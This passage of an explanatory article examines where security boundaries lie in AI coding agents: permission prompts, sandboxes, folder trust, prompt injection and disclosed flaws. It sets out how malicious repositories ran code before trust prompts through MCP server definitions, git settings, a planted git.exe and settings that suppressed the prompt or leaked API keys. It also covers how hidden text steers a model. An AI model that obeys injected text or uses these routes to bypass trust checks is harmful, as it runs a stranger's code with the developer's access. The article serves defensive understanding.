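# What counts as a security vulnerability in an AI coding agent

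## What a coding agent can reach, and what a security boundary is

An AI coding agent is a language model that carries out programming tasks by reading files, editing them and running commands, often on the developer's own computer. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Gemini CLI from Google and the agents inside code editors such as Cursor and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code). These agents are useful because access to a command line lets them install libraries, run tests and read error messages, which the developer would have to do if the model could only suggest code. The same access lets an agent delete a folder or send a password file to a stranger.

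Security researchers report behaviour of this kind to the companies that make the agents, and the two sides often disagree about whether it is a vulnerability. A researcher may report that a program started without the developer's knowledge. The company may accept every technical detail but reply that the product works as intended, because the developer had said the folder was trustworthy. These disputes are about where an agent's security boundaries lie. To follow them, readers need to know something about what happens between a model's output and a command running on a machine.

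### From a proposed action to a running command

A language model on its own produces text. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) uses the term "harness" for the software that turns this text into actions. The harness works in a loop. It assembles the model's input from the user's request, project files and the results of earlier steps. The model then outputs a tool call, a structured request to do one thing, such as edit a file or run the tests. The harness checks the request against its rules, asks the user for approval if the rules require it, carries out the action and adds the result to the next input. The harness does not include the model's weights or the code that the agent is editing.

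The harness has a large effect on how safely a given model behaves. Gertler and colleagues cite a preliminary OpenAI test of how readily its models compromised systems outside their task. The rate could be more than a hundred times lower with a production harness and system prompt than with a research set-up, though this figure applies only to that test.

Two parts of the harness matter most for security. The permission model decides which actions run automatically, which need approval and which the harness refuses. The sandbox uses the operating system, a container or a virtual machine to limit what the agent's commands can reach. Gertler and colleagues treat them separately because either can fail while the other works. A command can destroy a day's work inside an intact sandbox, which is a failure of permissions. Approval rules also cannot contain a process that has escaped its sandbox.

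In Claude Code's manual mode, for example, the agent starts with read-only access and displays a permission prompt, a request to approve one action, before it edits a file or runs most commands. The user can approve the action once or from then on. As of November 2026, however, interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code start in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. The user still has to answer some questions from the harness.

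A command that passes these checks ordinarily runs with the developer's own permissions, because the operating system grants rights to user accounts and a program that the harness starts under the developer's account inherits them all. Anthropic's documentation describes a "working directory boundary" in Claude Code, in which the file tools in manual mode ask before they read or write outside the folder where the agent started. But this boundary is a permission prompt, and a shell command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* similarly describes the company's own locally run agents as having direct access to system resources and no container isolation.

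Sandboxes narrow this reach only partly. The VS Code guide to secure development with AI notes that agent sandboxing covers supported processes, not every tool, and that the sandbox for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, allows outgoing network traffic by default. Unlike an approval prompt, a sandbox still limits the agent when the user approves the wrong command.

Prompts also need somebody to answer them. In a headless run, such as when an automated build starts an agent each time a contributor proposes a change, nobody is present, so the harness has to act on rules set beforehand.

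### What a repository brings with it

A repository, the folder that holds a project's files and their history, usually contains project configuration as well as source code. This includes settings, instruction files, extensions and server definitions, which the harness loads so that everyone on the team gets the same set-up. Some of it only adds text to the model's input, but the rest can start programs, sometimes before the model has proposed anything.

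| Project configuration | What it does | Can it start a program? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | Give the model standing guidance, such as naming conventions | Not by themselves |
| Settings | Change how the editor or harness behaves | Some can, by naming a program to use; others loosen approvals |
| Tasks and debugging set-ups | Describe how to build, test or debug the project | Yes |
| Hooks | Attach a command to an event, such as an agent's action | Yes |
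| MCP server definitions | Name helper programs that offer tools to the agent through the Model Context Protocol | Yes, where the server runs on the user's machine |
| Extensions, plugins and skills | Add features or packaged procedures | Yes, if they include code |

Even a careful team can mistake a line in an instruction file for an enforced rule. If the file says never to touch the customer database, the model will probably comply, but the harness doesn't enforce the instruction. Gertler and colleagues point out that this is true of all such guidance, so a check that must happen needs a control outside the model's discretion.

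Products differ in how they treat the items that do start programs. In VS Code, MCP servers defined in a project can start without another prompt once the user has trusted the folder. Claude Code asks about them separately, except in some kinds of session. Extensions have the widest reach because, according to VS Code's *Extension runtime security*, the component that runs them has the same permissions as the editor.

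### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

An instruction file can lead to a program being run, even though it doesn't start one itself, because the model that reads the file also proposes commands. A code comment, a bug report or a web page can do the same. Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that steers the model as if it were an instruction from the user.

David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre why prompt injection is hard to prevent. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. This resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so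 that the database never interprets a form entry as a command. A language model can't enforce that separation, because it receives everything as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train a model to favour the user's instructions, mark outside text as data or scan for suspicious phrases, but David C expects these measures only to lower the risk, not to remove it.

How much damage an injected instruction can do depends on the authority of the agent that follows it. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight design principles that security engineers still cite. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires, to limit the harm from accidents and errors. Another is that users and programs should have no access until it is granted. Hegelich, Sarhan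 and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, argue that coding agents routinely reverse this default, since they hold the user's access to files, credentials and the network from the moment they are installed. They have such broad access because nobody can predict which files and programs "fix this bug" will require, and an agent that stopped at every unforeseen need would save its user little work.

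Excess privilege is especially dangerous in a program that takes requests from more than one party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the incident that gave this problem its name. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler that collected statistics on its own use. To let it save them, the operators gave it permission to write in its home directory, where the company also kept its billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing records were lost.

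Hardy could not blame any line of the code, which was correct when written and became wrong when the operators added the licence. Checking file names would not have helped much, because some users had good reasons to write in that directory and the billing file was not the only sensitive one there. The compiler was running "with authority stemming from two sources", its user and its licence, and had no way to indicate which one a given request relied on. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. Users would have to give the compiler a token for the place where they wanted output, so they could not direct output to a place for which they had no token.

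Hegelich and colleagues apply the story to coding harnesses. One of the agent's masters is the person who installed it, and the other is whatever document or tool description the agent last retrieved. The roles differ somewhat from Hardy's. At Tymshare, the person giving the orders misused the compiler's authority, whereas with a coding agent, a third party uses a text to borrow the user's authority. The mechanism is still the same. The model names a file or a command, the user's account supplies the right to it, and nothing in the request shows who wanted it.

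David C accepts the comparison but thinks a language model is a worse case. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises them to limit what it can do. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The rule suits an assistant that sorts email, but it restricts a coding agent much more, because the agent's ordinary work is to read other people's code and then run it.

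### Lines with a promise and lines without one

In vulnerability reports, a security boundary is a line between areas of different trust that the maker promises to enforce and to repair if someone crosses it. The controls described so far are all useful, but without such a promise none of them is a security boundary. Microsoft's servicing criteria for Windows are a well-developed public example of such promises. Microsoft (2018) said it was publishing them so researchers would know which flaws to expect it to fix.

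In that document, a security boundary separates the programs and data of one area from those of another with a different level of trust. Microsoft lists ten for Windows, including those between users, between ordinary programs and the system's core, and between virtual machines. For every report, it then asks whether the flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough to meet the bar for servicing. If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance. If either is no, by default it will only consider the flaw for a future version of Windows. The first question was worded more bluntly in the June 2018 draft, according to The Register's *Microsoft reveals which Windows bugs it might decide not to fix* (2018), as whether the flaw broke a "promise" that Microsoft had committed to defending.

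Microsoft makes the same commitment for some protective features, such as BitLocker disk encryption, as it does for security boundaries. It classes others as defence in depth. These make an attack harder but have known limits by design, and a way round one is not enough by itself for Microsoft to issue a security update. User Account Control, the Windows dialog that asks for an administrator's consent before a program makes system-wide changes, is in this class. It is probably the closest thing in Windows to a coding agent's permission prompt. Microsoft does not promise that it is a security boundary, though millions of people have presumably taken it for one.

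The criteria also list components that people commonly mistake for security boundaries. One is the separation between an administrator and the ordinary Windows kernel, which doesn't count because administrators already control the device's security and can switch off its protections. The same reasoning applies to agents. If an agent overwrites its user's files because of something it read in a repository, it crosses neither the user boundary nor the kernel boundary, because the account it ran under had permission to change those files. Windows has enforced its boundaries correctly, so any commitment about what the agent may do with that account has to come from the agent's maker.

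If a company defines a vulnerability as a broken security promise, its answers are predictable and its engineers don't have to treat every missed precaution as an emergency. But the company also writes the test that it will later apply to itself. Microsoft says components "are not considered boundaries unless explicitly named as such", and it reserves the right to depart from its criteria in either direction. Saltzer and Schroeder instead called a use of information unauthorised if it was "contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information", whether or not it also broke a constraint that the system was supposed to enforce. A developer whose agent has just sent out a password will apply their definition, while the company's security team will check what the product promised.

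However, Saltzer and Schroeder give developers a reason not to rely on permission prompts for security. They observed that systems without real protection often have features that prevent mistakes, and thought it wrong to claim that such features provide any security. A permission prompt may be well worth having because it catches a model's mistakes, but it may still fail against someone who deliberately tries to defeat it.

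### Workspace Trust

Many coding agents now ask at the start whether the user trusts the folder. VS Code had already introduced this question, under the name Workspace Trust, in *May 2021 (version 1.57)* (2021). Until then, the editor and its extensions had each handled risky features separately, adding a local warning whenever someone pointed out another way for a project to run code. Dias (2021), writing for the VS Code team in *Workspace Trust*, called this "a losing battle" because users met a series of slightly different questions, none of which covered the whole project. The new feature replaced them with one question, whether the user trusted the project's authors. If the user said no, the folder opened in Restricted Mode, which disabled or limited tasks, debugging, extensions and some of the project's settings.

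Dias justified the design on the grounds that the user knows whether code came from an employer, a friend or a stranger, while an editor cannot detect whether it is malicious. Dias also pointed out that contributing to a project already means trusting its authors, since building or testing it runs their code. The team had first tried starting in Restricted Mode with a discreet notice and asking about trust only when a feature needed it. In trials, people overlooked the notice, assumed they had broken something and spent their time trying to fix it. So the team chose a large dialog that appeared before anything else.

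That choice lasted five years. In January 2026 the security firm Jamf's research group described attackers who sent developers malicious repositories, often as a supposed job assignment, and relied on them to click through the dialog. Daniel Imms of the VS Code team replied that Workspace Trust was the protection and that these users had waived it, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026). Imms doubted that the team would ever open every folder in Restricted Mode. But in June, VS Code's *Visual Studio Code 1.126* (2026) announced that new folders would open in that mode, with a banner in place of the dialog.

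Coding agents adopted the pattern. Claude Code displays a trust prompt when someone starts an interactive session in an unfamiliar folder. Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders* describes a similar dialog and a "safe mode" that ignores the project's settings. According to IBM's *Trusted folders*, the company's agent, Bob Shell, waits for approval before loading any project configuration. The editor Zed made a restricted mode its default after researchers at the security firm Mindgard showed that a project's settings could run code as soon as a user opened it. VS Code has since extended its own Restricted Mode, which now switches off AI agents and, by default, the terminal.

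It is not entirely clear whether Workspace Trust is a boundary in the Windows sense, though its history suggests that it is. Microsoft stated in the 2021 release notes that the feature addresses the vulnerability CVE-2021-34529, so it was then treating the feature as a fix for a security flaw. In the current VS Code documentation, Microsoft calls it "an extra layer of security", which sounds like defence in depth, but also tells users in the passage on agents to "rely on the Workspace Trust boundary".

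### A stranger's repository, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to correct the date format in a small calendar program that a stranger published. The repository contains the source code, tests, an instruction file with a request for short function names, and the definition of an MCP server that looks up documentation. All of it is harmless, but there are still five places where someone could draw a security boundary between the stranger's material and the developer's machine.

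The first possible boundary is the download. Copying files to a disk does not ordinarily run them, and a boundary here would leave everything afterwards to the developer's judgement of the source. This is convenient for toolmakers but hard on a developer who downloaded the code to inspect it.

Next the developer opens the folder. A security boundary at this point is a promise that viewing the files is safe, because the editor or agent displays them without applying any of the project's risky settings or starting any of its programs. If the documentation server started now, it would start before the developer had made any decision.

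Once the developer agrees to trust the project, the harness loads the project configuration and, in some products, launches the server without asking again. A maker who puts the security boundary here promises that nothing from the project runs before the developer agrees, and treats what happens afterwards as the developer's decision. Dias's argument supports this, since the developer will soon run the stranger's tests anyway. But the developer may have been thinking only of the calendar's source code, and may not have known about the server. The harness also saves the answer, so if the stranger adds a second server next month, the earlier approval may cover it. Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism towards any system that saves the result of an earlier check.

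The agent now reads the code, edits one function and proposes to run the tests. A security boundary at each action would require a separate approval for every consequential step. But the approval prompt shows only the command that starts the tests, not what the tests will do. The tests are the stranger's code, and they would run under the developer's account.

The last line is the edge of the sandbox, if the developer has turned one on. When one of the tests tries to save a temporary file in the developer's home folder, outside the project, the operating system blocks the write regardless of what the model inferred, what the developer clicked or what the stranger intended. Inside the project folder, the tests can still overwrite the function the agent has just edited.

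Suppose the temporary file does turn up in the home folder. If the sandbox was on and should have blocked it, the developer has found a way past a boundary that the maker may have promised to enforce. If there was no sandbox and the developer had approved the test command, then by Anthropic's description of its own product, nothing has gone wrong.

A report of the first kind may end in a CVE record, a numbered public entry in the international catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) assigns the number. Each CNA is an organisation that covers an agreed scope, and the maker may itself be one. The entry often carries a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score, which combines a few ratings of the flaw into a measure of severity from 0 to 10.

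## The view that the user's decision to trust a folder is the boundary

Anthropic draws Claude Code's security boundary at the user's answer to the trust prompt. Its fullest explanation is a reply to the cybersecurity company Immersive Labs, which had reported a way for a repository to run code (remote code execution, or RCE). Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) reprints the reply, in which Anthropic wrote that its model "places the security boundary at the trust decision". Once the user trusts a folder, that decision covers the project configuration and any "content subsequently checked out into it, including other branches". A branch is a parallel version of a project's files, and checking one out puts that version in the folder. Anthropic added that VS Code's Workspace Trust works the same way, and that a malicious change to an already trusted repository is "outside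 the threat model of the trust prompt".

The company behind the code editor Cursor takes a related position. Its forum statement, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, describes a "shared responsibility model" in which customers decide which repositories, MCP servers and tools to bring into a workspace, and Cursor gives them controls for managing the risk. Reports that depend on malicious material already being in the workspace generally fall outside Cursor's bug bounty, which pays researchers for finding flaws.

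Anthropic and Cursor differ on when the user becomes responsible. Anthropic accepts responsibility for what happens before the user agrees to trust the folder. In its statement, Cursor holds the customer responsible for choosing the repository, and a customer can open one without Cursor asking whether to trust it.

### Why the line might belong at one decision

The argument for this view starts with Dias's point that building or testing a project runs its authors' code anyway. This applies even more strongly to agents, because building and testing are much of what people use them for.

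Dias also argued that the user knows where the code came from, while software cannot tell whether the code is malicious. Immersive Labs disagrees with Anthropic's conclusion but concedes that even a human reviewer could not tell some malicious server definitions from legitimate ones.

So a person has to decide at some point, and one clear question is better than the many separate warnings that VS Code abandoned. A single question also makes the promise easy to check. In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Yaniv Nizry of the code-analysis company Sonar checked it by logging which files Claude Code opened, and which commands it ran, before the trust prompt. If such a log shows a program chosen by the repository, the promise has failed, regardless of the author's intentions or how much the user understood.

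The drawback is that the user gets an all-or-nothing choice. Immersive Labs complains that someone who declines to trust a folder cannot use Claude Code there at all. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examines code that runs after the trust decision but before the user's first request. It gives the example of a take-home interview task that arrives with a request to open it in a coding agent. The applicant is free to refuse but has a strong reason to agree.

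Anthropic also saves the user's choice for each project folder. The exception is the user's home folder, where trust lasts only for the current session and no setting can make it permanent. Anthropic gives no reason for this, but permanent trust in the home folder would usually cover most of what a person keeps on the computer.

### Four flaws that Anthropic accepted

Anthropic has repeatedly treated a failure before the trust decision as a vulnerability. Two of the best documented cases come from Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point, whose *Caught in the Hook* gives a full timeline. Two others have public entries, *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source packages, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026).

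| CVE record | What went wrong | Anthropic's fix | Publication | Promise broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536 | A project's MCP servers could start while the trust prompt was still waiting for an answer | Version 1.0.111, September 2025 | 3 October 2025 | No project code runs until the user accepts |
| CVE-2026-21852 | A project setting could send the user's access key to an attacker | Version 2.0.65, December 2025 | 21 January 2026 | The project cannot redirect the user's data until the user accepts |
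| CVE-2026-33068 | A project setting could stop the trust prompt from appearing | Version 2.1.53 | 19 March 2026 | The user sees the question when first opening a folder |
| CVE-2026-40068 | A repository could pass itself off as part of a folder the user had already trusted | Version 2.1.84 | 24 April 2026 | Trust in one folder does not extend to another |

CVE-2025-59536 is the simplest case. When Donenfeld and Vanunu tested the flaw with a harmless calculator program, the calculator opened before they had answered the trust prompt. MITRE's official entry, *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), attributes the flaw to a bug in the prompt's implementation. Anthropic fixed the flaw by making MCP servers wait for the user's approval even if the repository's settings had approved them in advance.

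Debian's *CVE-2026-21852* describes a flaw in which Claude Code read a setting in the repository and sent requests to the address it found there before displaying the trust prompt. Those requests carried the user's API key, which identifies a customer and allows charges to the account. Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that a thief could also use the key to read and delete files that colleagues had stored in the same online workspace. No code from the project ran, so a rule about what "runs" would not cover this flaw, and the promise must cover anything in the repository that takes effect before the prompt. Anthropic fixed the flaw by blocking all network requests until the user agrees. Donenfeld and Vanunu date the fix to 28 December 2025, but the version number suggests an earlier release, since Nizry's dates imply that version 2.0.71 was out by 16 December.

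CVE-2026-33068 is harder to place before or after the decision, because the user never got to make one. According to OSV, Claude Code read its permission mode from the settings files, including the repository's, before determining whether to show the trust prompt. A repository could therefore set a permissive mode and suppress the prompt. OSV lists a severity score of 7.7 out of 10. The flaw still fits Anthropic's view, since a trust prompt gives little protection if the untrusted material can suppress it.

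In CVE-2026-40068, Claude Code applied a user's approval of one folder to a stranger's project. It relied on an unchecked file in the stranger's repository to work out which folder the repository belonged to. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, notes that the attacker had to know or guess the location of a folder the victim trusted. Anthropic fixed the flaw anyway, which makes sense only if trust applies to a particular folder.

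All four fit the rule that nothing in a folder may take effect until the user has accepted the trust prompt for that folder, which is slightly wider than "no code before the prompt". Other accepted reports fit it too. GitLab lists CVE-2025-59041, reported by NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which let commands run before the user had decided. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes another way to do this, using plugins for a package manager (a program that installs software libraries).

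Anthropic's response to an earlier report from Check Point does not fit the rule that Anthropic stated in 2026. On 21 July 2025, Check Point's researchers told Anthropic that once a user had accepted the trust prompt, Claude Code ran a project's hooks, which are commands attached to events, without asking again. They had expected it to ask because the prompt said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". Under the 2026 rule, running the hooks was ordinary behaviour in a trusted folder. But in August 2025 Anthropic published a security advisory and strengthened the warning in the prompt. It was apparently willing then to treat a misleading prompt as a flaw, even though the user had accepted it. That is much closer to the view, at issue in the disputes over TrustFall and GhostApproval, that approval counts only if the user knew what they were approving.

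### The branch from a stranger

Immersive Labs tested what happens after a user has trusted a folder. In its example, the maintainer of an open-source project trusted the project's folder months ago. A stranger proposes a change, and the maintainer switches to the stranger's branch to review it and opens Claude Code. The branch contains a new MCP server definition, and Claude Code starts that server before the maintainer has typed anything, even if the maintainer has not signed in to an Anthropic account.

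Immersive Labs reported this to Anthropic's bug bounty, which replied that the behaviour was "working as designed". Anthropic said that running project configuration after a change of branch crosses no security boundary, and that being signed out is not a boundary for local MCP servers either. Immersive Labs accepts that Anthropic applied its threat model correctly but objects to the model itself, arguing that trusting a repository is different from trusting every branch that anyone proposes for it.

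In both this case and CVE-2026-40068, a stranger's program ran because of permission the user had given before seeing the stranger's files. Anthropic called one a vulnerability and the other intended design because it attaches trust to a location. New material in a trusted folder inherits the earlier decision, while material in a different folder needs a new one. This is a workable rule for software, which can check a file's location much more easily than its origin.

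But the user was supposed to judge who wrote the code, not where it is stored. Dias argued for asking users because they know whose code they are opening, and in the Immersive Labs case the author changes while the folder stays the same. The best reason for asking users at all is therefore a reason not to apply their earlier answer to a stranger's branch.

The comparison with build tools is also weaker here. A maintainer who reviews a proposed change has not yet decided to run it, and one purpose of the review is to find out whether running it would be safe. Stopping the MCP server would have achieved little if the maintainer intended to test the branch straight away, but if the maintainer only wanted to read it, opening the agent had already started the server before they could check whether it was safe. In February, Donenfeld and Vanunu had listed malicious proposed changes among the ways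 an attacker could deliver project configuration. They observed that developers tend to treat configuration files as background information and review them less carefully than source code.

A maintainer who had read Anthropic's documentation could reasonably have expected a warning. In August 2026, Anthropic listed "new MCP servers" as requiring trust verification. According to its current documentation, a project's servers still get their own approval prompt, except in some sessions. Immersive Labs reports no such prompt on the stranger's branch, and Anthropic's reply does not explain its absence. Perhaps an earlier approval covered the server, but Immersive Labs mentions none.

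Immersive Labs proposes that when the user grants trust, the harness should record a fingerprint of each configuration file that can start a program. If one of these files later changed, the harness would name it and ask for trust again. The company admits that some users would click through these prompts, and that someone with access to the machine could alter the stored fingerprints. The first problem is more serious, given what happened with repeated warnings in VS Code. Still, in most projects these files probably change far less often than source code, so the prompts might be rare enough for people to read.

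### Code that ran before the question

The Immersive Labs dispute is about how much a user permits by trusting a folder. The view also requires that nothing happen before the user agrees to trust it. That requirement is less controversial, but companies have found it surprisingly hard to meet.

Part of the problem comes from Git, which coding agents often run at start-up to find out which branch they are on and what has changed. Git reads some of its settings from the repository, and a few of them can specify another program to run. If the harness calls Git before asking whether the user trusts the folder, Git may run a program specified in those settings.

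Microsoft encountered this problem in 2021. It fixed the flaw (CVE-2021-43891) in VS Code 1.63.1 by blocking Git operations until the user trusted the folder, according to the blogger paddo in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (2026). JetBrains, which makes competing code editors, fixed a similar flaw.

Nizry found the same weakness in Claude Code. Version 2.0.34, released on 5 November 2025, stopped running the Git command involved before the trust prompt. But version 2.0.50 still ran several other Git commands before the prompt, and Nizry could exploit one of them. Nizry also found that Claude Code's project settings could start programs before the user answered the prompt. Anthropic had fixed both problems by 16 December, in version 2.0.71.

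The first weakness returned six months later in version 2.1.193, which Anthropic released on 25 June 2026. The security company Manifold Security found it, and Anthropic had fixed it again by version 2.1.196. Manifold also checked other products and published its results on 1 September under the name GitSpawn. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws in seven agents, four of them still open that day. Manifold said it had seen the same pattern in other agents, which it did not name.

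| Agent | Response to Manifold's report | Status on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| goose | Acknowledged it; CVE-2026-72718, severity score 7.0 | Fixed |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Published three CVE records for flaws of this class | Fixed |
| Cursor | Closed it as a duplicate; paddo found no advisory | Fixed |
| Claude Code, at start-up | Closed it as a duplicate of a report from the same day | Fixed |
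| Claude Code, in a cloud review command | Closed it as a duplicate of an internal ticket | Open |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | Accepted it | Open |
| Grok Build (xAI) | Closed it as a duplicate of a report xAI had labelled "informative" | Open |
| Hermes Agent | Did not assess it, after six contacts from Manifold; has a CVE number | Open |

The Hacker News reports that the repository's program could run before the user accepted the trust prompt in Claude Code and Hermes Agent, and that it ran before the user signed in to Qwen Code and on the first keystroke in Grok Build. The goose advisory describes a review command that ran the program with no trust prompt. OpenAI said that in Codex the program ran outside the sandbox and without asking for approval.

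These attacks work only if the repository arrives as a complete copy of somebody's files, for instance in a shared archive or on a USB stick, because an ordinary download through Git leaves the dangerous settings behind. They therefore don't affect most casual browsing of public projects, but they can still arrive in an archive from a client or a folder from a colleague, which people often hand to an agent.

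In all of these cases the flaw was in the harness and the model was not involved, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped. Permission prompts did not help either, because they apply to actions that the model proposes, and here the harness called Git on its own.

paddo thinks the repairs differ in kind. VS Code put Git as a whole behind the trust decision. In paddo's reading, Anthropic's more recent approach is to remove dangerous settings each time Claude Code calls Git, which means that every new feature needs the same precaution. The cloud review command arrived after Sonar's findings and did not have it. This explains the second Claude Code flaw well. But Anthropic's repair in November 2025 had also moved a Git command behind the trust decision, and the old behaviour returned anyway. A gate of that kind has to cover every call, and somebody has to test that it still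 does after each release.

Five of Manifold's eight reports were duplicates, and paddo concludes that other researchers had found the same flaws independently. That is probably true of most of the five, but one matched an internal Anthropic ticket. On 4 September, paddo tried the start-up flaw on version 2.1.259 of Claude Code and could not reproduce it. paddo did not test the cloud review command, which Manifold had found vulnerable three days earlier.

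Most of the companies treated these reports as real faults, which suggests that they regard the trust decision as a boundary to defend. The exception is xAI, which used the label "informative", usually given to reports that call for no security fix.

### Mindgard and Cursor

A trust decision can serve as a boundary only if the product prompts the user to make one, and Cursor does not by default. Its documentation, *Agent Security*, says that Workspace Trust is available but switched off. A user who turns it on can open unfamiliar projects in restricted mode, which "breaks AI features". For untrusted repositories, Cursor recommends a basic text editor instead.

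On 15 December 2025 Mindgard told Cursor about a flaw in its Windows version. When a user opened a project, Cursor looked for Git in several places, including the project folder, and would run a program that a stranger had put there under Git's name, without asking or warning the user. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* gives the history of the report. Cursor's head of security replied in January, after Mindgard had publicly asked for a contact, and blamed a failed automation for the delay. Mindgard then resubmitted the report through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for companies. The report was closed as informative and out of scope on 16 January, then reopened the same day after HackerOne reproduced the flaw. Mindgard asked for news in February, March and April but got no substantive answer, and it published the details on 14 July 2026.

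Cursor replied publicly that the report was out of scope under its shared responsibility model. It pointed out that the flaw affected only Windows, and only when the project already contained a malicious program with a particular name. Customers who expected to handle malicious repositories could turn on Workspace Trust, and organisations could enforce it on every machine. Cursor accepted responsibility for not telling Mindgard its decision promptly. The argument matters to many people because the company claims more than 50,000 business customers, according to The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility*.

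Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* accepts shared responsibility in principle but argues that it depends on users being able to see the decision they are making. Developers open unfamiliar repositories every day to inspect them, and expect that looking at files will not run them. Mindgard adds that the makers of several other Git tools had taken responsibility for the same kind of flaw and fixed it. It also doubts that restricted mode would have protected users from the flaw in Cursor, because the program ran while Cursor was loading the project, and Cursor had not publicly shown that the mode would have stopped it.

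Mindgard's argument is stronger. The narrow conditions that Cursor lists affect how severe the flaw was, but they do not show that the customer had agreed to anything. Under Anthropic's version of the view, this would have been a vulnerability, because a stranger's program ran before the user had made any trust decision. If opening the folder counted as that decision, as Cursor could argue, a trust prompt would be redundant. A product can ask first and still be useful. Zed, which uses restricted mode by default, does not start the project's own servers until the user answers, but it starts tools that the user installed for all projects as usual.

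Cursor has since changed the software. In an August update to its statement, it said the editor no longer looks for Git in the open folder and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. It is less clear when Cursor fixed the flaw. In a forum thread, *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry for the git.exe (CWE-426)*, a customer cited press reports in which Cursor said it had dealt with the flaw on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. Mindgard's last dated test was on 30 April. The customer's security team had suspended use of Cursor because it could find no official statement, and the customer asked whether Cursor had changed the code or was only relying on Workspace Trust. Cursor replied that the code had changed and that the criticism of its communication was fair.

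The flaw also has a CVE record, CVE-2026-63093, which was published on 17 July by VulnCheck, a security company and CNA, rather than by Cursor. The entry, MITRE's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), lists its severity as 8.7 under the newest version of CVSS and 8.8 under the previous one.

A second dispute that summer concerned Cursor's command-line agent, which does have a trust prompt. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, Manifold reported on 20 July that a repository could run a command before the user answered the prompt. Cursor released a version that moved the command behind the prompt on 23 July, then closed the report as informative on 29 July without publishing an advisory. Manifold says Cursor's reasons were that the user had to clone or open an attacker's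 repository and that the report had not shown a way around Workspace Trust.

The second reason is hard to reconcile with the fix, which made the command wait for the trust prompt. Manifold responded to the first reason that people use the product to work on cloned repositories, and that Cursor had accepted the same condition in 2025 for CVE-2025-64109, a similar flaw scored 8.8. All four of Anthropic's CVE records also share that condition. A trust prompt exists to protect people who open a stranger's repository, so if opening one disqualified a report, no failure of the prompt could count as a vulnerability.

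## The view that only operating-system isolation is a boundary

Some makers of coding agents regard the trust prompt, like every permission prompt, as a convenience and make no security promises about it. They hold that only a user account, a container or a virtual machine limits what an agent can do. In the example of the stranger's calendar program, they would put the security boundary at the edge of the sandbox. If the developer has no sandbox, the agent is limited only by the account it runs under.

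Pi, an open-source coding agent by Mario Zechner, is the clearest example of this view. Zechner calls the security measures in other agents "mostly security theater" (*What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, 2025). Pi therefore runs commands and edits files without asking the user, and no second model checks the commands first.

Zechner argues that once an agent can write and run code, checks on its individual actions no longer contain it. Stopping it from sending data out would mean cutting off its network access, which would make it mostly useless. Restricting it to a list of permitted sites would not be enough, because an attacker can work around the list. A coding agent needs to read private data, run code and use the network, and these abilities are enough to steal the data. Zechner adds that everybody turns off the confirmation prompts to get work done. In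 its summary of a later talk, the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) attributes to Zechner the milder claim that repeated confirmations are not a sufficient security model for everyone.

The programmer Simon Willison describes the same behaviour among users. Approving almost every command is tedious, and it makes an agent much worse at solving problems by trial and error. The alternative is a mode that approves everything, which Willison considers both dangerous and the key to the most productive results.

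Zechner is right that prompts cannot contain a determined attacker, and Anthropic concedes this about its own folder boundary. But calling them "theater" goes too far, because prompts still let users catch a model's mistakes. *Security*, the policy of another open-source agent, OpenCode, more exactly describes the permission system as a "UX feature" that keeps users aware of what the agent is doing, and directs anyone who needs isolation to use a container or something similar.

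### Three ways of running Pi

Pi's developers tell users to treat the commands a model produces as untrusted. They say that watching the agent work on screen, relying on project trust and checking its edits afterwards "do not create a security boundary". Safety comes from limiting what Pi can reach, which depends on how the user runs it.

In the simplest setup, Pi runs directly on the computer under the user's account and can access anything that account can. Starting Pi in a particular folder does not confine it to that folder. Running Pi under a separate account limits what it can access, although it still shares the operating system and the network with the machine's other users.

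A user can instead run all of Pi inside a container, virtual machine or sandbox, which its developers consider usually the strongest practical option. Files and processes outside are then safe unless the user exposes them, but users nearly always expose something. According to Pi's isolation guide, an agent with write access to a shared project folder can change the real files, and every process in a container can read the credentials passed into it. Some managed sandboxes avoid the credential problem by keeping the real key outside and adding it to outgoing requests.

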